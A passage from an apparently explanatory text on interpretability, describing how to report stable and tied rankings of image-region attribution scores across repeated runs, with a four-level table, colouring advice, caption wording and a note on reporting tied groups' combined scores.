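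Averaging over models therefore suits claims about what networks trained on these photographs tend to use, but it doesn't explain why one network classified a particular photograph as a dog.

### Reporting A to H

Suppose repeated runs on one model show that each score can vary by up to 0.025. A never falls below 0.875 and no other region rises above 0.545. All ten pairs among B to F can change order, but none of these regions falls as low as G. The result has four levels:

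| Level | Regions | Supported statement | Share of total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Above every other region | 24% |
| 2 | B, C, D, E, F | No settled order among them | 68% |
| 3 | G | Below B to F and above H | 5% |
| 4 | H | Below every other region | 3% |

Regions B to F should have the same colour, because five slightly different shades would suggest an order. The caption could read: "Region A scored highest in all 20 runs. B to F share a colour because their order varied between runs. G and H scored lower in every run."

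Caraker and colleagues recommend also reporting a tied group's total, which is useful if the scores add up to something meaningful. Here, A is the highest-scoring region, but the five tied regions have a combined score almost three times as large. The total also varies less, relative to its size, than the individual scores do. If each score had an independent standard deviation of 0.02, the group's total of 2.50 would have a standard deviation of only 0.045. The total varies even less if one region's score tends to rise when another's falls, as with the two pixels in the XRAI example.

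If there is room for only three regions, showing A alone and mentioning the five tied regions in the caption is more accurate than showing A, B and C.
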